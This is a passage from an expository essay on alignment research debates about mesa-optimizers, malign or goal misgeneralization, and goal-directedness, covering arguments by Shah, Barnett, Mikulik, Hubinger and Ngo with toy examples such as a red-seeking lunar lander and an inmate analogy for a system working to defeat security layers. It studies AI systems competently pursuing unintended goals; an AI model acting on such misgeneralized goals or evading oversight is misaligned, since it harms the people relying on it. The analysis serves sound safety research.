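Shah's views in the table look more consistent if he used "mesa-optimizer" both in the paper's strict sense and in a looser sense that covers any trained system that can itself learn, reason or solve new problems, by whatever mechanism. He could then think a strict mesa-optimizer unlikely and a loose one nearly inevitable.

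There is good evidence that he used the looser sense. In the August interview he described training a system by gradient descent until it "has inside of it a way to learn", and said that this was "sort of what it means to be a mesa optimizer". He gave his 70% estimate in a conversation where he also predicted that the resulting system would have a "mishmash" of heuristics that nobody could divide into objectives and intelligence. These two predictions are hard to reconcile under the strict definition, but they fit together easily if a mesa-optimizer is a system that has learned how to learn.

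In the newsletter, Shah similarly expected learned optimizers but doubted that most intelligence worked by evaluating options, which was how the paper had defined its optimizers. He supported his "quite likely" by noting that one can think of humans as optimizers that evolution learned. In the same issue he discussed Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, which separates systems that evaluate many options from systems that steer without doing so. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot try every path to its target before choosing one. Shah thought that most of what people call intelligence was closer to steering.

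In June, Shah had used humans as his model of a learned optimizer. In December, he applied the strict sense of the term and summarized Barnett's argument that humans would not qualify as mesa-optimizers, because presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective that people then try to maximize. The change came from the stricter definition rather than any new discovery about the brain. Shah strongly agreed with Barnett's post, but warned readers that it was not independent evidence, because Barnett had written it right after a conversation with him.

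In the June 2020 comment, Shah argued that deep learning needs so much data that it could not reach human performance by learning each task separately, since it would have to relearn how the world works every time. He concluded that if AGI came mainly from deep learning, then deep learning must have created a new optimizing system, and that system would be the AGI. A reader objected that developers could train a giant model to predict real-world data, then build an interface that consulted the model to carry out tasks. The combination might count as AGI, but it did not seem like mesa-optimization. Shah agreed that it did not fit the paper's definition of mesa-optimization, but wrote that he disliked that definition and usually used the term to mean that running the trained model "instantiates a computation that does 'reasoning'".

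In August 2020 he explained that he had read the paper this way because he had taken its talk of search as an illustration of learning in general, without consciously deciding to. Since then he had found that the people he talked to about the paper understood "search" differently and disagreed about how closely to tie mesa-optimization to it. The authors' shorter descriptions allow such a broad reading. On AXRP, Hubinger introduced a mesa-optimizer as "a model which is itself doing optimization", which could cover a great deal without the added requirements about candidates and a stored objective.

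Distinguishing the two senses does not resolve every inconsistency, however. In the August interview, Shah explained mesa-optimization using the minimax program for tic-tac-toe, which is a search in the strictest sense. He also argued that heuristics could not have produced very good replicators, so evolution had to create humans who could optimize for themselves. Yet in June he had written that heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, and surviving and reproducing is surely a realistic task. The best reading is that the June claim is about what enough capacity and training could achieve in principle, and the August claim is about what a slow and inefficient training process will find in practice. That distinction is sensible, but accepting it means accepting much of the paper's argument, which was also about where a limited training process would put its effort.

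Shah's August 2019 estimate also does not fully match his 2020 argument. He argued in 2020 that if anything that learns and reasons counts as a mesa-optimizer in the loose sense, then AGI from deep learning should be one almost by definition. In 2019 he had put the probability at only about 70%, even assuming AGI from essentially current techniques. Perhaps he had a narrower sense in mind then, or perhaps he later became more confident. He had stressed that such estimates were rough, so the gap may not mean much.

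Shah's doubt about a separate objective was more consistent than his use of the word. He expressed it in the June 2019 comments, the interview and the December opinion. In June 2020, he considered it a point in favor of Flint's approach that "search" and "mesa objective" were less natural terms there. Some readers still found his position hard to follow. Around 2022, one forum writer mentioned that neither they nor Shah expected mesa-optimizers to appear in practice, and a reader of the 2020 comment asked whether Shah had changed his mind.

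A participant in one discussion of the looser sense joked about being a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search nearly everywhere. Shah replied in August 2020 that, on that view, any AGI policy produced by deep reinforcement learning would be a mesa-optimizer by definition, so hardly any experiment could make the prediction more or less likely. He had also noted in June 2020 that his argument for the loose prediction gave little indication of which task the inner system would optimize for, and that it might even be a task that people could redirect with instructions.

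Although Shah called strict mesa-optimizers very unlikely in his December comment, he still expected powerful systems to show what Barnett called malign generalization, in which a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. He hoped future research would not specialize in agents that search explicitly.

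## How an agent without search can pursue the wrong goal

In December 2019, Matthew Barnett developed doubts like Shah's into an argument about definitions. He argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that the strict definition excludes humans and some plain cases of learned misbehavior. A month later, in *Malign generalization without internal search*, he described an agent that never compares its options but still travels competently to the wrong place. Nobody seriously disputed that such an agent could exist, but readers disagreed about whether anything built this way could become powerful and whether it would turn out to have an objective after all.

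### Are humans mesa-optimizers?

Barnett thought humans, the paper's own example of evolved optimizers, "clearly" fail its definition, because most of the optimizing that people do is implicit.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on LessWrong, was unconvinced. He said the September 11 attackers must have searched for a plan that served an explicit aim, and asked for examples of highly dangerous people who hadn't done so. Barnett granted that some deliberation would count as search, such as listing possible actions in a spreadsheet and choosing the one with the lowest cost, and that terrorist organizations might do a lot of it. But he was talking about ordinary behavior, like walking around, looking for food or working at a job. He thought the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives before it acts, so heuristics have already narrowed the options to those few before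 any selection begins.

The paper measures optimization power in bits, and choosing the best of four options takes two bits. If habit and intuition narrow a million possible actions down to those four, they supply about 18 bits. The million is arbitrary, but deliberate comparison would still contribute only a minor share if the number were much smaller. One reply was that deliberate comparison continually trains habit and intuition, in which case it matters more than its share of any single decision suggests.

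Another reader pointed out that some human optimization is explicit, such as working out how to get out of debt, and asked whether a system that optimizes only part of the time counts. The definition requires a system to search internally, but the system can do other things too. On a natural reading, a person comparing ways to pay off a debt qualifies at least while doing so, unless the standard they use must be easy to extract from the brain, so "clearly" was too strong. In his reply, Barnett made a better point, that a single objective function describes people badly. He imagined evolution trying to keep humans aligned with genetic fitness by modeling them as optimizers, and he expected the model to fail rather easily.

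### Keys and chests

Barnett's other counterexample was a maze he had invented earlier in 2019, after Hubinger suggested that somebody create a mesa-optimizer to study. An agent moves around a grid that contains walls, keys and chests. It picks up a key by moving onto the key's square, and opens a chest by moving onto the chest's square while carrying a key. Opening a chest uses up both the key and the chest. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

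In the training mazes, chests are common and keys are scarce. In a maze with 20 chests and three keys, for example, the agent can open at most three chests, and it will run into plenty of chests on its way from one key to the next. A policy of going after keys therefore earns about as much as a policy of going after chests. In a maze with 20 keys and three chests, three keys are enough to open everything, and the other 17 are worthless. An agent that learned to go after keys will still spend its time gathering them.

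Barnett wanted the test maze to be much larger than any maze in training. If the agent navigated it easily and collected many keys but opened few chests, its navigation skill would have carried over but its objective would not. He also suggested writing two agents by hand, one to collect keys as well as possible and one to open chests as well as possible, and checking which of them the trained agent resembled. He compared the setup to human appetite. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, and people still crave them now that they are abundant.

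The failure might depend on how much of the maze the agent can see. One commenter thought that an agent that saw the whole maze could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which works just as well when keys are common. An agent that saw only the five-by-five patch around it would be more likely to pick up every key it came across.

Barnett designed the maze to demonstrate a mesa-optimizer, but by December he was using it to show that the same failure can happen without one. He described a small feedforward network, in which information passes once from input to output. This network can rely on a heuristic of moving toward a key if one is in sight and along the wall otherwise. It does not plan a route or compare plans. An observer would probably assume that it searches for the action that yields the most keys. Barnett agreed that this would be a good model of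 its behavior, but he thought that examining the network's internals would give a better one.

The network makes only one comparison, at the very end, when the output layer gives each possible move a number and the agent makes the move with the highest number. These numbers come straight from the heuristic. The network does not predict where each move would lead and rate the result by a stored standard such as "more keys is better", so the comparison is not search, even though it involves candidates and scores. If picking the highest output were enough to make a network an optimizer, even an image classifier that picks "cat" over "dog" would be one.

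Some readers noticed this problem when Barnett first proposed the maze. One asked why it mattered whether the agent was searching, given that the risk came from capabilities that generalize when the objective doesn't. Another liked the maze as a demonstration of failed inner alignment, but doubted that collecting keys would show mesa-optimization if the policy was very simple.

### Malign generalization

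Barnett recommended that researchers call the problem "malign generalization" instead. By his definition, it happens when developers train a system on one objective and its effect after deployment is so bad that they would have preferred it to fail completely. He found this definition more intuitive than the paper's account, and less dependent on theory, because it doesn't refer to what happens inside the system.

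He credited the term to Hjalmar Wijk, who had used it in *Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment*, which tries to state the alignment problem without words like "agency", "goals" or "optimization". A commenter then pointed out that Wijk had taken it from Paul Christiano, though with a slightly different meaning. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had distinguished benign from malign failures in an essay of 1 February 2018 about preventing machine-learning systems from ever failing too badly. A failure is benign if the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it can't handle, and malign if the system keeps behaving competently but serves an unintended goal.

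Wijk defines a malign failure without reference to a goal, as one where the system "generalizes 'competently' but not in the way we want", with potentially catastrophic effects. In his example, developers run simulations until they find a robot that clears garbage dumps. They release it at a real dump, which it clears by building self-replicating machines that go on to consume the Earth. The robot knows only how to build these machines from materials found in a dump, so it is impressive but not generally intelligent.

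Barnett's definition leaves out competence too, which makes it broader than he probably intended. Suppose an automatic insulin pump misreads a new type of sensor and delivers a fatal dose. Its users would much rather it had switched itself off, so the failure is malign by Barnett's definition. Christiano would have classed it as benign because the pump was simply malfunctioning, though he acknowledged that benign failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high. But Barnett said elsewhere in the post that he was concerned with capabilities that carry over without the right objective, so it seems fair to read competence into his definition.

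Wijk had not meant the term to replace talk of mesa-optimizers. He hypothesized that if training favors simple descriptions and tests performance in enough different situations, most of the models it could produce will choose actions by calculating which has the highest expected value under some internal standard. If so, avoiding malign generalization is mostly a matter of avoiding misaligned mesa-optimizers. Wijk saw reasons to doubt the hypothesis, but he hoped it was true because he thought such models' behavior in new situations would be easier to predict. Barnett used Wijk's vocabulary without adopting this hypothesis.

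Later researchers generally preferred the name "goal misgeneralization". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the failure in trained agents, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) described it without the structural assumptions that Hubinger and colleagues made.

In December 2019, though, Barnett offered little beyond the maze example. Wei Dai asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization, and said he wasn't sure what Barnett was worried about. Barnett admitted that he had not argued the point adequately. For the time being, he argued that if humans are dangerous but are not mesa-optimizers, then a system can be dangerous without being a mesa-optimizer. The argument is valid, but Wei Dai had disputed the premise that humans are not mesa-optimizers. Barnett gave himself about a 50% chance of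 writing another post with detailed examples.

### The red-seeking lander

Barnett's January post centers on what he called a "switch case" agent, after the programming instruction that selects a block of code according to the value of a variable. The agent repeatedly takes in an observation, decides which of several states the world is in, and performs the sequence of actions listed for that state. It never ranks possible actions by an internal objective.

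Barnett's example is a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a simple simulation that researchers use to test reinforcement learning. The agent earns its reward by setting the craft down on a landing pad. What makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that two flags enclose it, but Barnett supposed that every pad in training is also painted red. The agent might then learn to respond to the color and ignore the flags. He wrote out what its rules could look like:

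| What the agent senses | Left thruster | Right thruster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ground to the left | 45% | 50% | Moves left |
| Red ground to the right | 50% | 45% | Moves right |
| Red ground directly below | 35% | 35% | Descends |

Suppose that after training the agent meets a blue landing pad on its right and a crater painted red on its left. It senses red to the left, so the right thruster fires harder and pushes the craft left. This repeats on every pass through the loop until the crater is directly below. Then both thrusters drop to 35% and the craft lands in the crater. The blue pad has no influence, with or without flags, because none of the rules involves flags.

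The example needs the red crater. If the moon had only blue pads and gray ground, none of the three rules would apply and the agent would do nothing useful, which would be a benign failure. A malign failure requires something in the new environment that triggers the learned rules and leads the agent to the wrong place.

Barnett had called this outcome catastrophic, but he later added a note conceding that the word might be too strong for a craft that lands safely in a crater. The lander doesn't meet his own definition, because a lander that failed completely would presumably crash, which is worse. He offered a replacement that does meet it, a lunar vehicle that drives into the red crater when it would have done better to sit still and wait for instructions.

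The agent locates the red ground accurately, but its designers didn't want it to go there. Barnett described the agent as mistaken about where the landing pad is, though he warned against taking this literally. One could equally well say that it has a goal that conflicts with its designers' goal. The choice of description matters because if the failure were simply a false belief, one might expect the agent to correct itself as it learned more about the world. Better knowledge of where the red ground is will only take this agent to the crater more reliably. A commenter replied that if one can switch so easily between "wrong belief" and "wrong goal", perhaps the agent has neither and both descriptions are anthropomorphic, but had no alternative to suggest.

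### Rules that call on searches

A lander with three rules is too simple to be dangerous. Barnett anticipated the objection that only agents that search could become competent enough to cause a real catastrophe, and he answered it by making the rules more powerful. Each rule could call a subroutine, a separate piece of program that does a job and returns the result. The subroutines could be arbitrarily complicated, such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris, while the outer loop stayed the same. Barnett saw no fundamental barrier to such an agent becoming highly competent. He allowed some of the subroutines to perform powerful searches, which he thought would cancel out any competitive advantage of agents built around search.

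One commenter asked, "Computing the fastest route to Paris doesn't involve search?" The commenter thought the example could work only if no subroutine searched over actions and the subroutines, run in their usual order, did not together perform such a search. An agent like that is possible in principle, since it could be an enormous lookup table, but the commenter doubted that it could compete with agents that search at least as much as humans do. They asked why humans evolved to search if bundles of heuristics were just as good in complicated environments.

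The commenter then sketched an agent of Barnett's type. If it is in pain, it cries and flails. If it sees an attractive mate straight ahead, it moves forward and grins. Otherwise, it searches for the action that will give it the most grandchildren. Deleting the two reflexes would hardly change the agent, so the commenter saw no reason to stop calling it an optimizer.

Barnett answered that the fault in his example lay outside the search. A delivery robot, for example, might have a rule that treats any building with a red roof as the depot, and a route planner that finds the quickest way there. In a new town, the rule picks out a school, and the planner compares hundreds of routes and returns the fastest one to the school. The planner's objective, to minimize travel time, is what the designers wanted, so inspecting the planner would reveal nothing wrong. The error is in the rule that chose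 the destination. This is a counterexample to the claim that inner alignment can fail only through a search with a misaligned objective.

The commenter accepted this and withdrew the objection, explaining that they had taken Barnett to mean agents with no search at all, an understandable misreading given the post's title. The misreading also shows how much Barnett had conceded. The lander, which does no search, isn't powerful. The upgraded agent may be, but it probably owes much of that power to search. Barnett had shown that the misaligned part of a system can lie outside its search, which is useful, but not that a system can become powerful without searching.

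Realistic systems may well search for some purposes and not for others. In a later forum dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant described a system that uses look-ahead search to choose its chess moves but tells jokes by repeating ones it has heard, regardless of their effect. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how much a system searches overall, because the answer differs between activities.

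Another commenter on Barnett's post offered ants as a borderline case. An ant colony searches its surroundings through the combined behavior of many ants, whether or not any single ant searches internally. Sometimes the ants follow one another in a circle, called a death spiral, which is hard to predict from the rules each ant follows. The ants are not competently achieving anything when this happens, so the failure is closer to Christiano's benign kind.

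### Is a switch statement an objective?

Hubinger objected on different grounds. He thought Barnett had described ordinary optimization "where the objective is determined by a switch statement". He found this plausible and thought it fit the framework of the 2019 paper. He agreed that in simple examples like the lander, capabilities could generalize without the objective doing so. But he still thought a system would need optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain about that".

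Barnett asked how a switch statement could determine an objective, which people normally think of as a score for how well an agent has achieved some goal. He imagined telling a person to become a doctor if a coin comes up heads and a lawyer if it comes up tails. One can write down a function for this person to maximize:

U = 1 if the coin lands heads and the person becomes a doctor, or if it lands tails and the person becomes a lawyer; U = 0 otherwise.

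Barnett found this unnatural and thought it simpler to call the person a switch-case agent. Hubinger found such piecewise objectives, which apply different standards in different cases, "quite reasonable and natural", and saw no reason to expect a learned objective to be smooth. A fixed switch statement is easy to understand, so he expected researchers with good tools for inspecting networks to read such an objective without much trouble. He was more worried about an agent whose objective and optimization continually alter each other, possibly through many layers. He thought humans seemed to work like this and that AI systems might too. Even in such an agent, he said, the robust capabilities would come from search.

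Barnett replied that an objective full of special cases explains nothing. One could say that a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its source code makes it display. This is true, but we learn no more about the calculator from it than from the source code. The bottle cap's behavioral objective has the same problem.

Each of them seems to be right about a different agent. Suppose the lander's left thruster loses half its power. When there is red ground to the right, the rule still sets the thrusters to 50% and 45%, but the left one now delivers only 25%, so the craft moves left, away from the red. The other two rules also move it left. An agent that predicted the effects of different settings and chose the one that brought it closest to red ground could turn down the right thruster to compensate, as long as its predictions took the fault into account. A list of thruster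 settings fully explains what Barnett's lander does, but it would not explain this second agent's behavior, which the goal of reaching red ground would.

The coin-flipper is like the agent that compensates, because a person who sets out to become a doctor has to choose a university, find money for the fees and change plans after failing an exam, all in service of one objective. This is still true if we call the objective piecewise. So Barnett made Hubinger's description more natural when he let his rules call searching subroutines, at least where the rule gives the search a goal. The calculator is a good argument against ascribing an objective to the original lander.

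The lander also shows that a goal can be fairly easy to change in a system that does no search. If somebody replaced "red" with "blue" in all three rules, the craft would land on blue pads, even though the rules contain no stored standard for scoring options. A trained network would not have its rules written out like this, but a person who found the part that detects red ground might be able to redirect the agent without finding any objective function.

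Published reactions suggest that Barnett's posts changed few minds. Shah, who had strongly agreed with the December post, summarized the January one in the Alignment Newsletter and noted that the heuristics might themselves involve search. He generally agreed that powerful agents could be "following heuristics" rather than searching, but reported that "others with differing intuitions did not find this post convincing". In the *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, an anonymous MIRI researcher leaned toward Barnett's side. The researcher did not think that removing internal search would entirely eliminate malign generalization, but suspected that what remained might belong to some category of misalignment other than inner alignment.

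## Goal-directedness as a looser description

A trained system may pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, and researchers can say so without knowing how the system pursues it. When Shah and Mikulik discussed Barnett's objections in December 2019, both wanted researchers to focus on this possibility. They would still talk about goals but stop insisting on an internal search. However, "goal" is hard to define without mentioning a mechanism, because under a loose enough definition everything has a goal.

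### Predicting a system from its goal

To take Dennett's intentional stance is to treat a system as though it had beliefs and goals, and to predict that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess program can predict, without seeing its code, that it will capture an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. On this view, a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it predicts its behavior well.

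Barnett distinguished two reasons for modeling something as an optimizer. We may know that it searches over strategies and picks the one that ranks highest under an explicit objective. Or we may not know how it works, and treating it as pursuing a goal is the best model we have. He linked the second reason to Dennett, and expected such models to be replaced by better ones once somebody examined the system's inner workings. He recommended a 2018 post in which Shah raised a similar worry. Shah suspected that people use "pursuing a goal" as a default model for anything that does interesting things, and thought that a model adopted out of ignorance deserves much less confidence in extreme scenarios.

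Describing a system by its goal can still be useful after we learn how the system works. A programmer who has read all of a chess program's code will still predict that it will capture a queen more quickly by asking what helps it win than by tracing the code. The goal description would become unnecessary only if it predicted badly, or if the code gave a simpler account of the same moves.

### Shah's three levels

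In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Shah suggested that if "mesa-optimizer" does not describe humans, researchers should fall back on the idea of malign generalization until they find a better one. When Mikulik asked what exactly this would mean, Shah described the worry at three levels. An imaginary cleaning robot that worked well in training can illustrate them.

| Level | What goes wrong | The robot in a new building |
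|---|---|---|
| Most general | The system generalizes in some arbitrary bad way | It pours water into the electrical sockets, and no goal accounts for this |
| Middle | It generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to ascribe a goal, and the goal is not the one it was trained on | It hides dirt under rugs, and finds other hiding places if somebody takes the rugs away |
| Most specific | It contains an explicit search algorithm, a model of the world and a utility function | It simulates ways of hiding dirt and picks the one with the best score for "no visible dirt" |

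A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Each level includes the ones before it, so a robot that fits the last row also fits the first two.

Shah thought that most people who read the 2019 paper ended up worrying about the most specific case. He wanted them to worry about the middle one and to test their proposed solutions against it. Ideally a solution would also handle the most general case, but he thought most would fail there, and he did not think that ruled them out. If people were going to worry about the wrong case by accident, he preferred that they choose the more general one. Testing proposals this way makes sense because a method that works by finding the robot's utility function might succeed in the most specific case but be useless in the middle one, where there may be no such function to find.

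Another reader in the thread used three prison inmates to illustrate why a system need not fit the strict description all the time. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol spends her days reading and socializing, but would walk through an open door if she came across one. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. Bob resembles Carol psychologically, but the prison's architect should group him with Alice. If five independent layers of security are each 90% reliable, the chance that all five fail by accident is one in 100,000. Carol will therefore almost certainly stay inside, but Bob will look for a way to make all five fail at once.

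The reader concluded that researchers should ask whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behavior, rather than all of it. Bob still plans, so the example alone does not show that search is unnecessary. A reply went further, describing the risk as capabilities that generalize when the objective does not, "where the objective is defined via the intentional stance". Under that description, a system could be risky whether or not it ever searched.

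### "Optimisers" and "Mesa≠Base"

Mikulik thought the 2019 paper had conflated two claims. The first, which he labeled "Optimisers", is that agents are well described as optimizers. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that agents' own goals generally differ from the criterion that selected them, however agents are best described. He was happy to give up Optimisers but wanted to keep Mesa≠Base, which he considered the primary claim.

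Barnett's argument about humans looks much less damaging once the claims are separated. If people rarely search for actions under an explicit objective, that counts against Optimisers, the claim that trained networks will search this way. Mesa≠Base, the claim that a network's objective can differ from the one it was trained on, is unaffected, because evolution selected people for reproducing and people clearly want other things.

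Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward*, from September 2019, three months before this exchange, centered on Mesa≠Base. In the essay, "reward" means the training score, and "utility" is a loose name for whatever the trained system itself pursues. He observed that if people cared about replication as such, donating sperm and eggs would be far more mainstream.

The essay returns to the maze agent trained on red doors and adds the possibility that it breaks down when the doors are blue, twitching or walking into walls. If it instead heads competently for either the doors or the red objects, an observer may want to ask which goal it has. Mikulik argued that the answer must depend on its policy, since its rewards in training would have been the same either way.

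Mikulik also argued that a policy cannot be pursuing its reward function, because training normally uses the reward only to adjust the policy between actions and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This seems too strong, since people save money for grandchildren they will never meet. But an agent does have to rely on some representation of its own when it acts, and this representation may or may not match the reward. Mikulik also drew this weaker conclusion, which is enough to support Mesa≠Base.

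He wrote in the essay that he read "optimiser" as a metaphor for goal-directedness and did not mean to imply any maximizing structure. A system that pursued the wrong goal competently, but not optimally, would worry him just as much. He was concerned that the term would make people think of one very specific failure, and two readers replied that they had understood it that way. More than a year later, he wrote that choosing "mesa-optimisation" as the paper's main new term had been a mistake. He would probably have preferred "learned goal-directedness", though he found it a mouthful.

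Shah's middle level is Mesa≠Base with goals understood through the intentional stance, and Mikulik said that he and Shah basically agreed. He admitted to using "mesa-optimiser" for the middle level, although this was "strictly" a misuse of the term. He objected only to falling back on malign generalization alone, because that idea doesn't refer to goals. He suspected that solutions to inner alignment would come from a definite view of how agents are structured. He thought such a view could assume goal-directedness, but that assuming optimization went too far.

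Mikulik answered the objection that nobody should make claims about a system's goals before there is a good account of what goals are. He replied that any account he could imagine would allow a distinction between a system's goal and the criterion that selected the system. That seems right, but it establishes only that the two can differ. The essay gives separate reasons for the stronger claim of Mesa≠Base, that they generally do differ: many objectives fit the same training behavior, and an agent with limited computing power will often do better to learn a convenient proxy than the reward itself. These reasons are claims about what training produces, so no definition of "goal" could make them true.

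### What does a goal rule out?

In a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah had already shown that talk of goals can become empty. He was answering an argument from decision theory that any highly intelligent system must be pursuing a goal. The argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

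Shah's reply was that every possible policy maximizes some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h; U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy could score more. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches, and it gave the bottle cap its behavioral objective. So "this system maximizes some utility function" rules out no behavior, and nobody can infer from it that the system has a goal in the ordinary sense.

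*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepted this as technically sound but argued that it missed an important connection between consistency and goals. Shah acknowledged that there might be other reasons to expect goals. He agreed that nobody would build an intelligent machine that only twitched, but pointed out that this is a fact about people, not a consequence of the theorem. He also expected a system that maximizes an explicitly stored utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since a function has to be relatively simple to be stored explicitly. A strict mesa-optimizer will therefore usually be goal-directed in the loose sense, but a goal-directed system need not be a mesa-optimizer.

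The trick works because one has to know the whole policy before writing down U. To ascribe a goal usefully, one has to name it before seeing the behavior. If an agent in a maze makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If exactly one of them is a shortest route to a red box, then "it is heading for the red box by the shortest route" rules out all the others. Some version of U fits every sequence, so saying that the agent maximizes U rules out none of them.

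In an earlier post in the same series, Shah had treated prediction in new circumstances as central to goal-directedness. He compared minimax and lookup-table programs for tic-tac-toe when the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses. His minimax program reads the rules, so it still plays perfectly, while the lookup table now loses to almost anyone. It is natural to describe only the minimax program as trying to win. A minimax program with its own built-in score for three in a row would keep trying to complete lines, and would lose whenever it succeeded. The goals "win the game" and "get three in a row" predict the same moves from this program under the ordinary rules, but only the second predicts its moves under the new ones.

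Suppose the maze agent's goal is either "reach a door" or "reach something red", and that with either goal it heads for its target 90% of the time. A thousand training mazes with red doors provide no evidence about which goal it has. But if the agent goes right in a maze with a blue door on the left and a red box on the right, "reach something red" becomes nine times as likely relative to "reach a door" as it was before. If it goes right in three such mazes, the factor is 729.

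The results can also count against both goals. If the agent goes left in five mazes out of ten and right in the other five, the assumption that it chooses by tossing a coin fits this record about 165 times better than either goal does. Evidence can therefore refute the claim that the agent has one of these goals, at least when the candidates are few and fixed in advance.

Going right every time would still not prove that the agent has a goal. It might simply turn toward any red patch it sees. One could test this by putting the red box behind a sheet of glass, so that the agent has to move away from the box at first in order to reach it. An agent that turns toward red will press against the glass, and an agent that is well described as trying to reach the box will go around. The test would not show whether the second agent compared routes or had learned some rule for getting past obstacles,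 and the looser description is meant to leave that open.

A harder problem is that other goals could always explain the same behavior. An agent that has gone to red boxes in every maze so far might be seeking red things, boxes, or the nearest object that isn't a door. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the goals that fit an agent's training rewards equally well the "training-compatible goal set". To make predictions, it assumes that training picks a goal from this set at random, with each equally likely. The paper presents this openly as a simplification. If training favors some kinds of goals over others, the predictions could be quite different, and the intentional stance doesn't show which goals those are.

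Shah, whose work that paper draws on, had become more cautious by then. He knew of no notion of "objective" that trained systems were likely to satisfy and that also predicted their behavior in new situations. He was inclined to stop saying that an AI "has an objective" and instead say what he expected it to do and why. This was a retreat from the middle level he had recommended in 2019, but he still found arguments about misaligned objectives plausible enough to justify work on alignment.

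### Ngo's six abilities

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tried to make goal-directedness more specific by distinguishing an agent's "design objectives", which are what it was selected or designed to do well at, from the goals that the agent itself wants to achieve. This is the same distinction as the one between a base objective and a mesa-objective. Insects, for example, contribute to complex societies by instinct, without understanding what they are contributing to. Ngo thought that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were probably similar.

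He found the intentional stance valuable but insufficient, because it yields good predictions only if we already know what goals a system is likely to have. We know this for people and familiar artifacts, but perhaps not for a network with a trillion parameters. A commenter disagreed, arguing that goals have to be fairly compact, so there are not that many to consider. The commenter objected instead that the stance gives no way to calculate how goal-directed a system is.

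Ngo also wanted to allow for systems that try to achieve a goal without taking the best action. An agent that fails to reach a door in a maze might not want to reach it, or it might be bad at mazes, and its behavior alone may not reveal which. He concluded that one has to examine how a system thinks. He called the 2019 definition of an optimizer a promising start, but he did not know what "explicitly represented" would mean for a human brain. He also complained that it puts gradient descent, which just keeps making small improvements, in the same category as a person making plans. He proposed replacing the definition with six abilities, each a matter of degree.

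| Ability | What a goal-directed system does | How a system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model leaves itself out of its picture of the world |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answerer considers only ways of splitting up a question |
| Consequentialism | Judges plans by the value of their outcomes | A person obeys a rule whatever the outcome |
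| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | An agent cares only about small-scale events |
| Coherence | Is unified behind the plan it judges best | A person is torn between conflicting goals |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | An agent repeats the same pattern regardless |

A calculator probably has none of Ngo's six abilities. Ngo thought a satellite navigation system was consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around congestion. Since a system can have each ability to a different degree, whether it "has goals" is no longer a single yes-or-no question, and two people who disagree about it can look for the particular ability they disagree about. Ngo did not expect intelligence to bring these abilities automatically. He argued that training has to select for them, and he could imagine a language model that had none of them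 but could answer questions no human can.

But this account is only partly an alternative to the 2019 definition. Planning requires a system to consider many possible courses of action, and consequentialism requires it to choose among them by the value of their outcomes. A commenter objected that the first three abilities together amount to "an optimizer in disguise", which still needs an objective to judge plans by. Ngo answered that his definition relied more on the system representing the values of its choices than on an explicit objective function, and admitted that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. His account is looser than the original because it treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, but unlike Shah's middle level, it still relies on a mechanism.

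Ngo argues in replies to other comments that two similar goals can predict the same behavior in ordinary situations but very different behavior when an extreme option is available. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make slightly more certain that one arrives. Hardly anyone does this, even if they can easily afford it, because people think of the task as "get a coffee" and not as "maximize the probability that I have coffee". Similarly, an AI rewarded for solving mathematics problems might acquire the goal of solving them by thinking, or of solving them by any means possible. If it never had a chance to acquire more resources during training, its behavior there would be consistent with either goal. Predicting what a system will do therefore requires knowing how far it will go to achieve its goal, as well as what the goal is.

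### Can anyone study goals directly?

One participant in the December thread thought Mikulik could easily get what he wanted if researchers redefined a mesa-optimizer as any system that the intentional stance describes well, because Mesa≠Base would then follow immediately. Mikulik agreed that such a definition was easy to write, but he wanted a term that didn't depend on any view of what goals are. He also thought goals were more than a way of interpreting behavior, because neuroscientists can study how goals and motivation work in the brain and people experience their own goals directly.

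Psychology provides good support for the first of these points. A commenter on *AGI safety from first principles* compared Ngo's idea of flexibility to the distinction psychologists draw between goal-directed behavior and habit. In a standard test, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then give it the same food away from the lever and make it ill afterward, so it no longer wants the food. When returned to the lever, which now gives no food, some rats press much less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the food. Others keep pressing out of habit, especially after long training. Damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, makes rats rely more on habit, while damage to a neighboring part has the opposite effect.

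Two rats can thus behave alike throughout training yet differ in a way that experimenters can locate in the brain. The test does not require the goal-directed rat to compare many plans or store a utility function. Mikulik needed a fact like this, where having a goal corresponds to something real inside the animal that people can investigate before settling on a theory of optimization.

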